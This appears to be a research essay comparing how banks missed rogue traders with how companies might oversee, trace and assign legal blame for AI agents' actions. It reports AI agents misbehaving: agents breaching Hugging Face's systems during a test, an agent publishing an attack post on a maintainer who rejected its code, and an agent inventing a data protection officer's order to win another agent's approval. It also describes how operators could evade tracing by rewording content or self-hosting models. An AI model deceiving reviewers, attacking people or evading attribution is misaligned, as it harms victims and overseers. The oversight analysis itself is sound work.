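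On 8 January, however, the back office had sent a copy of its data to the accounting department, which was calculating how much capital the bank had to hold against its risks. Cancelling the forwards in the trading system didn't remove them from that copy. The accountants got their first results on 15 January. These were much higher than they expected, and they traced the excess to the eight forwards.

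The accountants also heard that Kerviel had cancelled the trades, but they still needed to know how to treat them in the 2007 accounts, which they were closing. Kerviel claimed that another accounting team had approved how he had recorded the trades, but the team found no record of this. The middle office said it had received confirmations, but these were forged. At a meeting on 17 January, Kerviel learned that the calculation was so high partly because the bank had no collateral agreement with the small firm. He then said that the true counterparty was a different bank, which would have reduced the figure from about €3 billion to €390 million. That evening, staff asked him for a signed contract or another formal document.

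On 18 January, the case reached the trading division, where a member of staff was surprised that the trades were so large and that they were with a broker. Kerviel forwarded two more forged emails. At a meeting that evening, somebody suggested phoning a contact at the bank that Kerviel now named as the counterparty. The call, on Saturday 19 January, established that the trade was fictitious.

Twelve days passed between the first alert and the phone call, and for most of that time Kerviel was still building his €49 billion bet. A call on 8 January might have stopped him while the position was smaller. The discovery also involved some luck, because if he had cancelled the forwards two days earlier, they wouldn't have been in the accountants' copy.

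### Breaks that UBS let the trader explain

According to the FSA, UBS's internal auditors found in June 2010 that supervisors didn't always receive the reports they needed on cancelled and late trades. The auditors rated the issue medium risk, so it didn't go to the board's committees. They could close such issues on the evidence presented to them, without testing the remedy, and they were satisfied that UBS had resolved this one. In July 2011, they raised a more serious issue about the same alert system and set a deadline of 31 December for fixing it, more than three months after the fraud came to light.

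Other alerts did reach people with authority over Adoboli. His desk exceeded its risk limits four times between 23 June and 15 July 2011. After one breach, the supervisor congratulated the desk on its profit and reminded the traders to ask permission next time. After two others, nobody took any specific action.

In August, the supervisor learned of breaks caused by futures trades that Adoboli had entered late. He told the operations division that Adoboli would deal with them that day, but didn't ask why they had occurred. Eleven days later, he heard about internal futures trades with nobody on the other side. Adoboli said he had been too busy to enter some ETF trades and had used the futures as stand-ins. His managers told him in writing that this was unacceptable, but didn't properly investigate whether his explanation was true.

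A month-end check of the July accounts revealed a larger break, of 209 million Swiss francs. UBS staff raised it with senior people in the business on 19 August and formally asked Adoboli to explain it on 24 August. A risk committee discussed the break and decided that no money was at risk. Adoboli cleared it himself on 31 August, and UBS discovered the fraud two weeks later.

The operations staff saw their job as helping traders clear breaks, and some middle-office staff hoped to become traders themselves. The desk had produced so many breaks that junior staff expected more and didn't investigate them. The alert system let operations staff mark items for the supervisor's attention, but they appear never to have done so. Even the $1.6 billion of profit and loss that Adoboli asked the controllers to suspend didn't appear separately in the daily profit report until 18 August.

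### Who receives an alert about an agent

Little published evidence shows who receives or closes alerts about AI agents in real companies. Researchers have focused more on approval prompts, in which an agent pauses and asks a person to allow its next action.

When an action needs approval, an agent usually asks the person it is working for. This makes sense if the danger is a mistake or a hijacking, because that person knows what they wanted. It doesn't help if that person is the wrongdoer. If the manager with the £5,000 limit tells the agent to pay £40,000, the manager also receives the request and can approve it. UBS made the same mistake when it sent its report of cancelled and late futures trades only to the desk's own traders. The manager's approval may even help them later, since a colleague reading the log could mistake it for an independent review.

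*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes agents that consult a person only when their confidence falls below a threshold, an option available in Microsoft's Agent Framework. A manager might keep such an agent from asking by adding one false sentence to the instruction, such as a claim that a director has already approved the payment, because this could raise the agent's confidence above the threshold. Leeson, by comparison, had to ask a consultant to take his account out of the reports.

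The company could instead have the payment system send alerts to the finance department. It would also need a rule about who may close them, and the manager, the manager's subordinates and the agent would be poor choices. The system also shouldn't close an alert automatically when somebody reverses the payment, or the manager could make it disappear as Kerviel did on 9 January.

### How well people review agents' requests

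Even honest reviewers miss a lot. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the prompts are probably for safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't show that people are careless.

Hyrax, a software vendor, reports that Anthropic's human testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands in a test, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in this comparison because it used its safety data to justify replacing manual review as the default.

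People in other experiments were more alert, though still unreliable. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to judge agents' requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. For example, an agent that had built a file from forbidden data might ask to send it to an approved auditor.

| What reviewers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
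|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the action's overall effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Better evidence helped, but it roughly doubled the time per decision. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. The system in the last row took its facts from a record of the agent's actions, not from the agent's own account.

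In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the agent's task, such as reading private messages. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the excessive ones. Another group wrote rules in advance, but mostly chose to have the agent ask them each time. They approved 67% of the excessive requests that reached them.

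People also avoid reviewing what agents do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and links 105 of them to problems with user review. In 80 of those, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the prompt hadn't made clear what the command would do. Users may also keep approving requests out of habit, tiredness or pressure to finish a job, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners.

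A clearer display doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new way of showing an agent's steps made people more confident, especially when they were wrong.

In the experiments by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues, a large share of the requests were improper. Reviewers at a company would see far fewer improper requests, which would probably make them less watchful.

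### Two hundred alerts a day

Suppose a company's agents carry out 20,000 actions a day, two of which are improper. An alert system catches 90% of improper actions and wrongly flags 1% of proper ones. These numbers are invented, but many companies would be pleased with a system that accurate.

| | Actions | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Improper | 2 | 1.8 |
| Proper | 19,998 | 200.0 |
| Total | 20,000 | 201.8 |

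The company gets about 200 alerts on an average day, of which about two are real. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes about 17 hours, or slightly more than a full day's work for two people. A reviewer who closed every alert without reading it would be right about 99% of the time, and the mistakes could go unnoticed for weeks.

The number of actions causes much of the difficulty. If clerks made 500 payments a day, the same system would raise about five false alarms, which one person could review in half an hour. The company with agents would benefit more from cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% than from catching every improper action. At 0.1%, it would get about 22 alerts a day, one in 12 of them real, and could review them in under two hours. But a system that raises fewer false alarms might also miss more of the improper actions.

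Reviewers could cut the work to two hours by spending 35 seconds on each alert, about as long as people took with the fuller evidence in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. If reviewers also made mistakes at the same rate as the people in the experiment, they would wrongly close about a quarter to a third of the real alerts.

### Explanations that cost nothing

A busy reviewer will probably start with the explanation attached to an alert. Kerviel had to invent his own explanations, and they were often bad. On 15 January, an accountant who couldn't understand one took it to a manager, which helped keep the inquiry going. A language model can write a clear explanation for all 200 alerts in a few minutes, in the vocabulary of whichever department is asking. That would remove one of the few warning signs that Kerviel's colleagues had.

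If the agent can explain an improper payment as convincingly as a proper one, its explanation doesn't help the reviewer tell them apart, and the chance that the alert is real is still about one in 112. To judge the alert better, the reviewer needs evidence that couldn't have come from the manager or the agent, such as the contractor's answer to a phone call. If each call took 20 minutes, calling about every alert would take 67 hours a day, so the company would have to limit the calls to the largest or strangest payments.

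A firm might also use another agent to close routine alerts. The classifier in Anthropic's test did much better than people, but it was detecting dangerous commands, and a £40,000 payment can be improper only because of who asked for it. A reviewing agent may also believe a false claim about authority. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) describes experiments in which one AI agent tried to get another to approve a request, in one case by inventing an order from a data protection officer. The second agent approved 40% to 44% of requests when the first had made a false claim, compared with 27% when it hadn't. Some models made false claims much more often than others, so part of the difference may be due to which model was making the request.

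Counting alerts by person could help with the reviewers' workload. While Kerviel was trading, his 74 alerts came from about a dozen checks, and nobody added them up. After the fraud, Société Générale's inspectors looked for other rogue traders partly by checking whether alerts were concentrated on particular people. They examined 315 employees and found no other fraud of the same kind.

If the company's 200 daily false alarms were spread evenly among 400 employees who use agents, each would have two or three in a working week, and somebody with ten would stand out. This comparison works only if every alert names the employee who gave the instruction. If the alerts name only "payments-agent", ten from one manager will look the same as one each from ten managers.

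## Tracing an agent's act to an account and a person

A company that wants a manager's name on every alert already knows that the payments agent is its own, and needs to find out which employee instructed it. A stranger whom an agent has cheated or attacked must first find out whose agent it was.

The four banking cases offer no close parallel to the problem outsiders face in tracing an agent's act. The banks knew their traders' names, and the exchanges knew which firms' accounts the trades came through. SIMEX could therefore write to Leeson's company about account 88888, and Eurex could write to Société Générale. An agent that sends emails or visits websites needs no exchange membership, so the people who receive the emails or run the websites may not know whose agent it is.

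### A search of the vendor's logs

The victim of an agent's act has a record of what the agent did, but only the model's vendor has a record of the account behind the agent. Chocron and colleagues accept that investigators can already link the two by using court orders to obtain records from several companies and then combining them. But each incident needs its own investigation, and agents could cause incidents much faster than investigators can handle them.

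Their solution is to give the two sets of records something in common. Suppose an agent keeps sending a shop bogus refund requests. The shop complains to an authorised party, which might be the police or the abuse team of an online platform, and the search goes as follows:

1. The authorised party puts a distinctive signal in something the agent will read. In a reply to a refund request, this could be an invented reference code such as RMA-7T4Q19.
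2. It notes when the agent read the reply, then sends the code and a narrow time window to each participating vendor.
3. Each vendor searches the text that went into its models during that window and lists the sessions containing the code, with the accounts behind them.
4. The vendor warns or suspends the account holder, or passes the match on for investigation or legal action.

If nobody can write to the agent, the authorised party has to leave the signal where it expects the agent to go next, such as in a file on a server that an attacking agent seems likely to reach. If the guess is wrong, the search finds nothing, but it doesn't put an innocent person under suspicion.

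A reference code works only if it reaches the model unchanged. Some agents summarise what they read first, which can remove the code by accident, and an operator who wants to avoid detection can have a program reword everything. For those operators, Chocron and colleagues use ordinary traits instead of codes. These might be a caller's mood and habits of speech, or a web page's purpose, layout and style. The authorised party secretly picks a few traits from a longer list and works them into the content. The vendor then looks for sessions that contain most of them. Each trait is common, but the combination is much rarer within a few minutes of activity. The agent is also meant to need these traits for its task, so removing them should make it less capable.

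### How well the search worked

Chocron and colleagues tested the method on computer-generated conversations, public web pages and 15 hacking exercises built for the purpose. When nobody tampered with the input, the search found every code the researchers had planted in a conversation or in a server's response. The results for traits were less certain. The figures below are for five planted traits. The vendor had to find three of them in a conversation and four in the other settings.

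| Setting | Marked sessions found | Found after the operator reworded everything | Found after the operator rewrote every trait on the list | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

An operator who knew the full list of traits could therefore defeat most searches of conversations. Planting more traits made this harder. In a test with nine, the search still found 84.7% of conversations after the rewriting. The rewriting also doubled the length of the messages and lost more than a quarter of the names and numbers in them, and losing those details would presumably make a scam agent less effective. An operator could also have the agent ignore anything containing suspiciously many traits, but at the stricter settings the team tested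 for this, the agent would have ignored 84% of ordinary conversations and over 40% of ordinary web pages and exercises.

The last column matters most for innocent users. If 10,000 conversations were under way during the window, a false-match rate of 1.5% would put about 150 of them on the list along with the right one. A stricter rule of six traits out of nine would cut this to about 20, but it found only 79% of the marked conversations. The authorised party could also repeat the search with new traits. If the errors in the two searches were unrelated, only two or three of the 150 would match again, though someone whose conversations naturally have many of the traits might match every time. Chocron and colleagues treat the result as a ranked list for people to review, which seems right, since nobody should lose an account over a single match.

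The tests have weaknesses too. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect, and the false-match rate for hacking comes from only 150 sessions.

More seriously, the method can't trace an agent whose model runs on the operator's own machines, because no vendor has a log of it. Chocron and colleagues reply that even serious offenders use hosted models, which are convenient and more capable. They cite an espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code against about thirty targets, and a lone operator who used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies.

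Even a correct match identifies only an account. If the account belongs to a company with 5,000 employees, someone still has to trace the act to a person within the company.

### How Hugging Face learned whose agent had attacked it

The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, shows how an act can be attributed without any such system. OpenAI's agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July 2026. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had carried out the intrusion and said it had informed the police. It had records of more than 17,000 events, enough to reconstruct much of what the agent had done. But it didn't know which model the agent used or whether that model was hosted, so it couldn't tell whether any vendor had logs to search.

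The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. According to OpenAI's later technical report, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems on 19 July, but at first nothing connected this to Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at a third company. They reported the credentials to Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion. Hugging Face had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

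OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models had been responsible for the attack, during an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI hadn't intended the attack and didn't know about it, and it told Hugging Face about the likely connection on the day it found the evidence. Although nobody had been hiding, the two companies needed a week from the end of the intrusion to establish whose agents were responsible.

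The credentials, the outside account and the server name appeared in both companies' records, so they happened to link those records as a planted reference code would. A search of vendors' logs for the stolen credentials might have found the source sooner, but only if OpenAI had searched the logs of its internal tests as well as its customers' sessions. An operator with something to hide would have had no reason to report the credentials.

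### An operator who stayed anonymous

In another case from 2026, the operator did hide. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used charting library for the Python programming language. After he rejected code from an agent called MJ Rathbun, a post of about 1,100 words appeared on the agent's blog, accusing him of hypocrisy and selfishness. When The Decoder published *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*, the agent was still active on the code-sharing site GitHub and nobody had claimed it.

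The operator eventually came forward anonymously, according to Shambaugh's own account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog. The operator said the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts and that they switched between models from several companies, so no one vendor saw everything it did. They denied ordering the post or reading it in advance, and said they usually answered the agent's reports in five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The agent kept running for six days after the post.

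Shambaugh considered three explanations and gave his odds for each:

| Explanation | Odds |
|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the post without the operator's involvement | 75% |
| The operator ordered the post, or saw it and approved it | 20% |
| A person wrote it, or prompted a chatbot for it, and posed as an agent | 5% |

Several things suggested that the agent wrote the attack post itself. The code submission, the attack and a later apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity, and the research and writing came too fast for a person working by hand. The post also read like AI text, whereas the operator's statement had spelling mistakes and a more rambling style. But the operator could have sent the agent messages throughout those 59 hours, and the only independent record was the agent's public activity on GitHub. The operator supplied the file that set the agent's personality,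 which included the instruction "Don't stand down", and could have invented or edited it.

Shambaugh would have needed the messages between the operator and the agent, not just the operator's name, to tell which explanation was right. The operator chose which of those messages to publish. The vendors' logs could have supplied some of the others, but each vendor would have had only the part of the conversation that went through its own models.

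A person can also hide their role by pretending to be an AI agent. Shambaugh cites an estimate that people pretending to be bots were responsible for 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A vendor search would find nothing if a person had written the text without AI.

### Signed delegation inside a company

Unlike Shambaugh, a company can decide in advance what evidence an order must include before its payment system will accept it.

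*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a credential that lets the receiving system verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent is acting for a particular person, and that the person has given it the necessary permissions. The credential identifies the agent and the person, lists the permissions and carries a digital signature. The signature is a code calculated from the rest of the credential with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed the credential and that nobody has changed it since.

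The proposal builds on two standards that many websites already use. OAuth lets a person give a program limited access to an account without handing over the password, such as letting a scheduling app read their calendar. OpenID Connect lets a website confirm who has signed in. South and colleagues would add information about the agent and its limits. They also suggest separate credentials for separate settings, so that an assistant with access to someone's work documents couldn't use those documents to fill in personal forms.

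In the payments example, the manager would sign in and issue the agent a delegation to pay suppliers, which the company would cap at £5,000. The agent would attach the delegation to each order. If the manager asked for a £40,000 payment, the payment system would check the amount against the manager's limit, not the agent's £50,000 limit, and reject the order. If the system let the payment through, its log would at least include the manager's name as well as "payments-agent".

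The record becomes more fragile when one agent passes the job to another, because the second agent's order has to show that its authority came from the manager through the first agent. If a system between them replaces the delegation with its own shared password, every later action appears to come from that system rather than from the manager.

#### Standards still in draft

Much of the technology is old, but the rules for using it with agents are unfinished. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on a possible project to demonstrate such rules. In the concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how organisations can tie an agent's actions to a human authorisation that the person can't later deny. They limit the project at first to agents inside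 organisations, where there is more control, and leave outside agents from untrusted sources for later. The initial project would therefore help the company looking for its manager, but not Shambaugh.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In a post based on the comments, NIST wrote that many of the difficulties have troubled identity systems for decades. By November, NIST's cybersecurity centre had published a summary of the comments and was still inviting more, as NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* shows.

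More detailed proposals have come through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), where engineers develop many of the internet's technical standards. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, would give every agent exactly one identifier and credentials that expire quickly. When an agent acts for a user, the audit trail should record the user as well. They advise against the fixed keys that programs commonly use to connect to each other, because these keys last a long time and don't identify who is using them. They would also keep all credentials out of the language model's reach so that nobody could trick it into revealing them. Their employers include OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and the identity firm Okta.

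Two other drafts address weak points in the trail. Sweeney's *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026) combines existing tools so that cancelling one delegation also cancels those that depend on it, and so that tampering with the audit record can be detected. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence of the user's consent to delegations that pass through several agents. All three are working documents submitted to the IETF by individuals, not standards, and such drafts expire after six months.

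#### What each credential proves

Each kind of credential or record establishes a different part of the route from the payment to the manager.

| Credential or record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed shared key | Someone or something with a copy of the key sent the order | Which agent or person it was |
| Agent's own credential | Which agent sent the order | Who instructed the agent |
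| Manager's sign-in | Somebody signed in as the manager | Whether it was the manager |
| Signed delegation | The manager's account let this agent act within certain limits | Whether the manager asked for this payment |
| Chain of delegations | Which agents passed on the manager's authority | What each agent told the next |
| Logged instruction | What somebody typed under the manager's name | What the manager meant by it |

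A manager who signs a delegation on Monday has allowed the agent to pay suppliers, but has not necessarily asked for a particular payment it makes on Thursday. The company could close this gap by requiring the manager to approve the exact amount and payee of each large payment, using a code on the manager's phone. That would be strong evidence that the manager approved a £40,000 payment.

None of this proves intent. A manager who meant £4,000 and didn't read the screen would leave the same signature as one who wanted to get around the limit. But if the credentials show that a manager approved the exact amount, that manager can no longer claim the agent made it up.

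### How many agents are there?

A rule that every agent needs exactly one identifier works only if people can agree on what counts as one agent. Arbel and colleagues ask whether the home internet assistant in their story and its seventeen copies are one agent, because they start out identical, or eighteen, because each has its own task and memory. The copies also consult models from other companies, which might count as separate agents or as parts of a single effort.

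Finding the person responsible depends less on how many identifiers the copies have than on whether each identifier is linked to a person. If all eighteen copies share one, the company can't tell from the log which copy made a payment, but it can still trace the payment to the manager. If each copy has its own, the company needs a record that connects every copy to the manager and is kept after the copies have gone. A mistake in that record could attribute one person's payment to another. Separate identifiers also make it easy to spread suspicious acts across many short-lived agents, unless the company adds up the alerts for each manager.

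Arbel and colleagues expect people to take advantage of this, since starting another copy of a model is far easier than stealing a human identity. They also argue that careful users have a reason to keep their agents hard to trace, because any agent might do something for which its user is liable. If so, voluntary labelling would miss many of the agents that matter.

Besides the "thin" identity that ties an act to a human, they call for a "thick" identity, which would pick out an agent as a lasting unit with stable goals of its own. The law would need this to penalise an agent directly. They propose to provide both kinds of identity through the "A-corp", a company that AIs run and identifiable humans own. An act would legally count as the company's only if it had a digital certificate. The AIs in charge would have reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals, so in time the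 company should behave like a single agent.

That part of the argument depends on AIs having fairly stable goals and on a law that requires people to use A-corps. The certificate would lead an outsider to the owner, much as a vendor search leads to an account. If the owner were a large employer, somebody would still have to find the manager. An agent used to commit fraud could also act without a certificate, and the money would be gone even if the act had no legal effect.

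### Privacy, anonymity and the power of vendors

The vendor search examines all sessions active during the time window, nearly all of which have nothing to do with the incident. Chocron and colleagues answer that the search happens entirely within the vendor, so the authorised party never sees unrelated conversations, and that ordinary users don't have to register or identify themselves in advance. Vendors would accept requests only from authorised parties with a legitimate reason, limit the number of requests and record each one.

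This is a good answer to the fear that the police would read everyone's conversations. It does less for people listed by mistake, whose accounts would come under review because their sessions happened to share some ordinary traits. The protection also depends on who counts as authorised. Chocron and colleagues would include platforms' abuse teams and infrastructure companies as well as the police. A government could plant a code on a page that dissidents' agents were likely to read, then ask vendors for the matching accounts. The method can't distinguish this request from one about a scam, so the vendor and the courts would have to protect the dissidents.

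Requiring agents to carry signed delegations on the open internet could also stop people from using them anonymously. People have good reasons to want anonymity, such as when they ask about an illness or criticise an employer. South and colleagues want online spaces to be able to admit only agents with a verified person behind them, but they point to credentials that let someone prove they are a real person without revealing who they are. To identify that person, a victim would need somebody else to hold the name and release it when a court asked, as happens with many bank accounts. A leak from whoever held the names could expose everyone at once.

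Public tracing also has dangers. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and background but didn't publish them because he didn't want to start a witch hunt. He might also have been wrong about them, and people wrongly identified online are usually treated harshly.

A company log that can show who asked for a payment also records much of what employees type at work. The company could reduce the intrusion by keeping full records only for agents that can pay money, delete data or do similar harm, and by requiring two people from different departments to agree before anyone opens those records. Employees would still have less privacy than when they asked a colleague in person.

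The objection about vendors is perhaps the hardest to answer. The search depends on the vendor being honest, and Chocron and colleagues exclude vendors that are compromised or working with the operator. In the Hugging Face case, the vendor and the operator were the same company, so anyone requesting a search would have been asking OpenAI to look for evidence against itself. OpenAI came forward, but a system of attribution shouldn't depend on a vendor doing so. An outside auditor could check that a vendor had run a search, but this would give another organisation access to the logs.

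An investigator can also depend on vendors for the models used to analyse an attack. Hugging Face first tried leading hosted models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator's copy of an attack from a real one. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving its systems. An operator can make the same switch to avoid a vendor's logs, and a dishonest one has more reason to do so as vendors get better at tracing their customers.

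## Who answers in law when an agent carried out the act

Suppose the company's records prove that the manager asked for the £40,000 payment and knew about the £5,000 limit. The manager can still argue that the payment was authorised, because the director had watched larger payments go through for months without objecting. The limit a company writes down may differ from the one it enforces, and a court then has to decide which one applies.

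### What Kerviel's managers tolerated

Jérôme Kerviel's first manager at Société Générale let him trade outside his job. From November 2004, the two exchanged emails about bets on share indices that Kerviel opened and closed on the same day. Société Générale's inspectors thought neither his role nor his seniority justified these bets, and they found no written limit on them. In July 2005, the manager noticed that Kerviel had also held overnight an unhedged position of about €10 million in shares of the insurer Allianz. Kerviel got an informal reprimand.

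That manager resigned in January 2007, and nobody replaced him until April. In March, Kerviel approved the monthly results of his own main trading book. By the end of the month, he had built up a €5.5 billion position in futures.

Kerviel has always said that his bosses knowingly ignored what he was doing while it made money, Gulf Times reported. The inspectors found that his superiors knew neither the size of the hidden positions nor how he hid them. But the inspectors worked for the bank, and they couldn't question the former manager because he had left.

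In *Questions grow over SocGen's 2.2 billion euro tax rebate in Kerviel affair*, the journalist Martine Orange describes a note that an accountant wrote for French prosecutors in May 2008. The accountant thought it "barely plausible" that Kerviel's direct superior hadn't known, given the rising number of alerts. The accountant also pointed out that the bank had a financial reason to present the case as a complex fraud. It stood to gain about €2.2 billion in tax relief, which a company could claim only if failures in its own controls hadn't caused the loss. The superiors denied knowing, and the bank questioned why the note had surfaced only eight years later.

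On balance, the evidence suggests that Kerviel's superiors were careless rather than complicit. In 2007, he declared €25 million of profit from trading on the bank's own account, but the strategy he said he was using had earned only about €3 million. His superiors should have asked about the rest. But neither their failure to ask nor their tolerance of much smaller bets that ended the same day amounts to agreeing to a €49 billion bet. Kerviel's fictitious trades also falsified the figure his manager checked, which suggests that he was deceiving his manager too.

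### Guilt and damages in the French courts

A Paris court convicted Kerviel in 2010 of breach of trust, forgery and fraudulently entering data in a computer system, and ordered him to repay the full €4.9 billion. An appeal court upheld this in 2012. The Cour de cassation (2014), France's highest court for criminal cases, upheld the conviction and the five-year prison sentence but quashed the damages. According to Le Club des juristes (2016), a French legal think tank, this reversed the established rule that criminal courts couldn't reduce the compensation for a deliberate property crime, even if the victim's own fault had contributed to the loss.

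In September 2016, the Versailles appeal court cut the damages to €1 million, about 0.02% of the loss. It held that Kerviel couldn't have lost so much without the bank's "woefully inadequate" checks, according to Business Recorder's *French 'rogue trader' Kerviel must pay 1.0 million euros to bank* (2016). In *Societe Generale's position following the ruling of the Versailles Court of appeal*, the bank stressed that the judges had still found Kerviel liable and had accepted that the bank had lost €4.9 billion.

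An employment tribunal had also awarded Kerviel about €450,000 that June. Mediapart reported that the tribunal held the bank had dismissed him for the consequences of his trades, not for the trades themselves. The bank appealed and won, and Kerviel took the dispute to the Cour de cassation (2021).

The courts upheld Kerviel's conviction but removed nearly all of his debt because of the bank's failings. A company that sued its manager over the £40,000 could face the same argument about its own failings, at least in France. If its payment log showed that nobody had questioned forty earlier payments over managers' limits, the manager's lawyer would want that log as evidence.

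### Fraud without false accounting

Prosecutors can prove a concealed fraud and still fail to prove that the defendant falsified a record. The London jury that convicted Kweku Adoboli of two counts of fraud by abuse of position also acquitted him of four counts of false accounting. The judge gave him concurrent prison sentences of four and seven years. In 2015, the Financial Conduct Authority banned him from all regulated financial work.

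Fraud by abuse of position, under the Fraud Act 2006, applies to someone whose position requires them to protect another's financial interests. They must dishonestly abuse that position, intending to make a gain or to expose the other to a loss. False accounting, under the Theft Act 1968, requires a dishonest act involving an accounting record, such as falsifying or hiding it. A trader could therefore commit fraud by abuse of position by betting far beyond a limit, whatever a jury thought of a particular accounting entry. English juries don't give reasons, so nobody can say why this jury distinguished between the charges as it did.

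An AI agent could make false accounting harder to prove. Suppose a manager's agent pays a contractor £40,000 and describes the payment in the ledger as routine maintenance. Prosecutors would need the manager's instruction to the agent to tell who chose that description. If the manager dictated it, they have evidence of both false accounting and abuse of a position of trust, but if the model chose it, the manager may have abused that position without falsifying anything.

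The case against UBS itself required no proof of intent. The FSA fined the bank £29.7 million because it hadn't taken reasonable care to control its business or run it with due skill and diligence. The fine would have been £42.4 million if UBS hadn't settled early. The regulator had already fined UBS £8 million in 2009 for poor supervision in another part of its London branch, and it expects firms to check whether a weakness found in one business exists in others. A company can therefore be fined for weak controls that made an employee's fraud easier, even if it was the victim of that fraud.

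### Committing a crime through someone or something else

Under the doctrine of innocent agency, a person who uses an unwitting human to carry out a crime counts as the perpetrator. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, cites the old English case of Saunders and Archer. Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple and she, not knowing it was poisoned, passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murdering the child.

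The doctrine applies most naturally if a person stands between the manager and the payment. If the manager falsely tells a clerk that a director has approved the £40,000, and the clerk releases it, the clerk is an innocent agent. An AI agent isn't a person in law, so a court may not need the doctrine. It can treat the AI agent as a tool and the manager as the person who made the payment.

A US federal appeals court reasoned this way in August 2026, in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity's AI assistant can act for its users on Amazon's website, and Amazon accused Perplexity of breaking a federal law against unauthorised access to computers. The court held that the users were accessing the site, with the assistant's help. The assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", according to McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. The judges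 were deciding only whether to keep a temporary order against Perplexity, and they expressly left open whether the company might be liable under other laws, including for harm its assistant caused. The ruling therefore helps a prosecutor who wants to treat the manager as the payer, but it doesn't settle the point.

Even if a court treated the payment as the manager's own act, prosecutors would still have to prove that the manager intended it. They would have to rule out a typing error, a malfunction and an outsider's hidden instruction.

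Proof also gets harder if the agent goes further than the manager intended, for example by paying £40,000 when the manager dishonestly asked for £8,000. Krook suggests that users answer for a larger crime of the same kind if they foresaw it as possible. But he relies on a 1985 case, *Chan Wing-siu*, whose rule the UK Supreme Court rejected in *Jogee* in 2016. Foreseeing another person's crime is now only evidence of intending to help with it. A court would also have to decide whether rules about human accomplices apply to software.

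### Choosing not to know

The doctrine of wilful blindness is meant to stop wrongdoers from escaping guilt by avoiding the facts. Under *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a US Supreme Court case, the person must believe that a fact is very probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Courts can then treat the person as having known. Krook thinks the doctrine could apply to people whom an agent hires for small jobs, if they suspect a crime and decide not to ask questions.

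A manager who notices that an agent ignores limits could switch off its warnings and then give it a large invoice. The changed settings would be good evidence that the manager acted deliberately. Evidence of what the manager believed would be harder to find, unless he or she had earlier complained about the fault or joked about it with colleagues.

A manager who approves 200 requests without reading them has been careless, but carelessness isn't wilful blindness. Letting an agent act without approval isn't wilful blindness either. The operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh on its blog, told it to respond to people without asking first. Proving wilful blindness would require evidence that the operator already thought such an attack very likely. The log alone may not show whether a manager simply never reads the requests or is afraid to read them.

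### When the employer has to pay

Under vicarious liability, an employer can be liable for an employee's wrong even if it did nothing wrong itself. English law requires a close connection between the wrong and the employee's job. In 2020, the UK Supreme Court found no such connection when an employee with a grudge against the supermarket chain Morrisons leaked his colleagues' personal data. If a manager misused the company's payments agent while arranging payments, the wrong would be much more closely connected to the manager's job.

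Vicarious liability helps only if someone outside the company suffers the loss. If the £40,000 was the company's own money, the company is the victim, as the banks were. If the agent took it from a client's account on the manager's instructions, the client could sue the company without proving that the directors knew, but would have to show that an employee had done wrong. If the company blamed a malfunction, the client would probably need to argue that the company itself had been negligent or had broken its contract.

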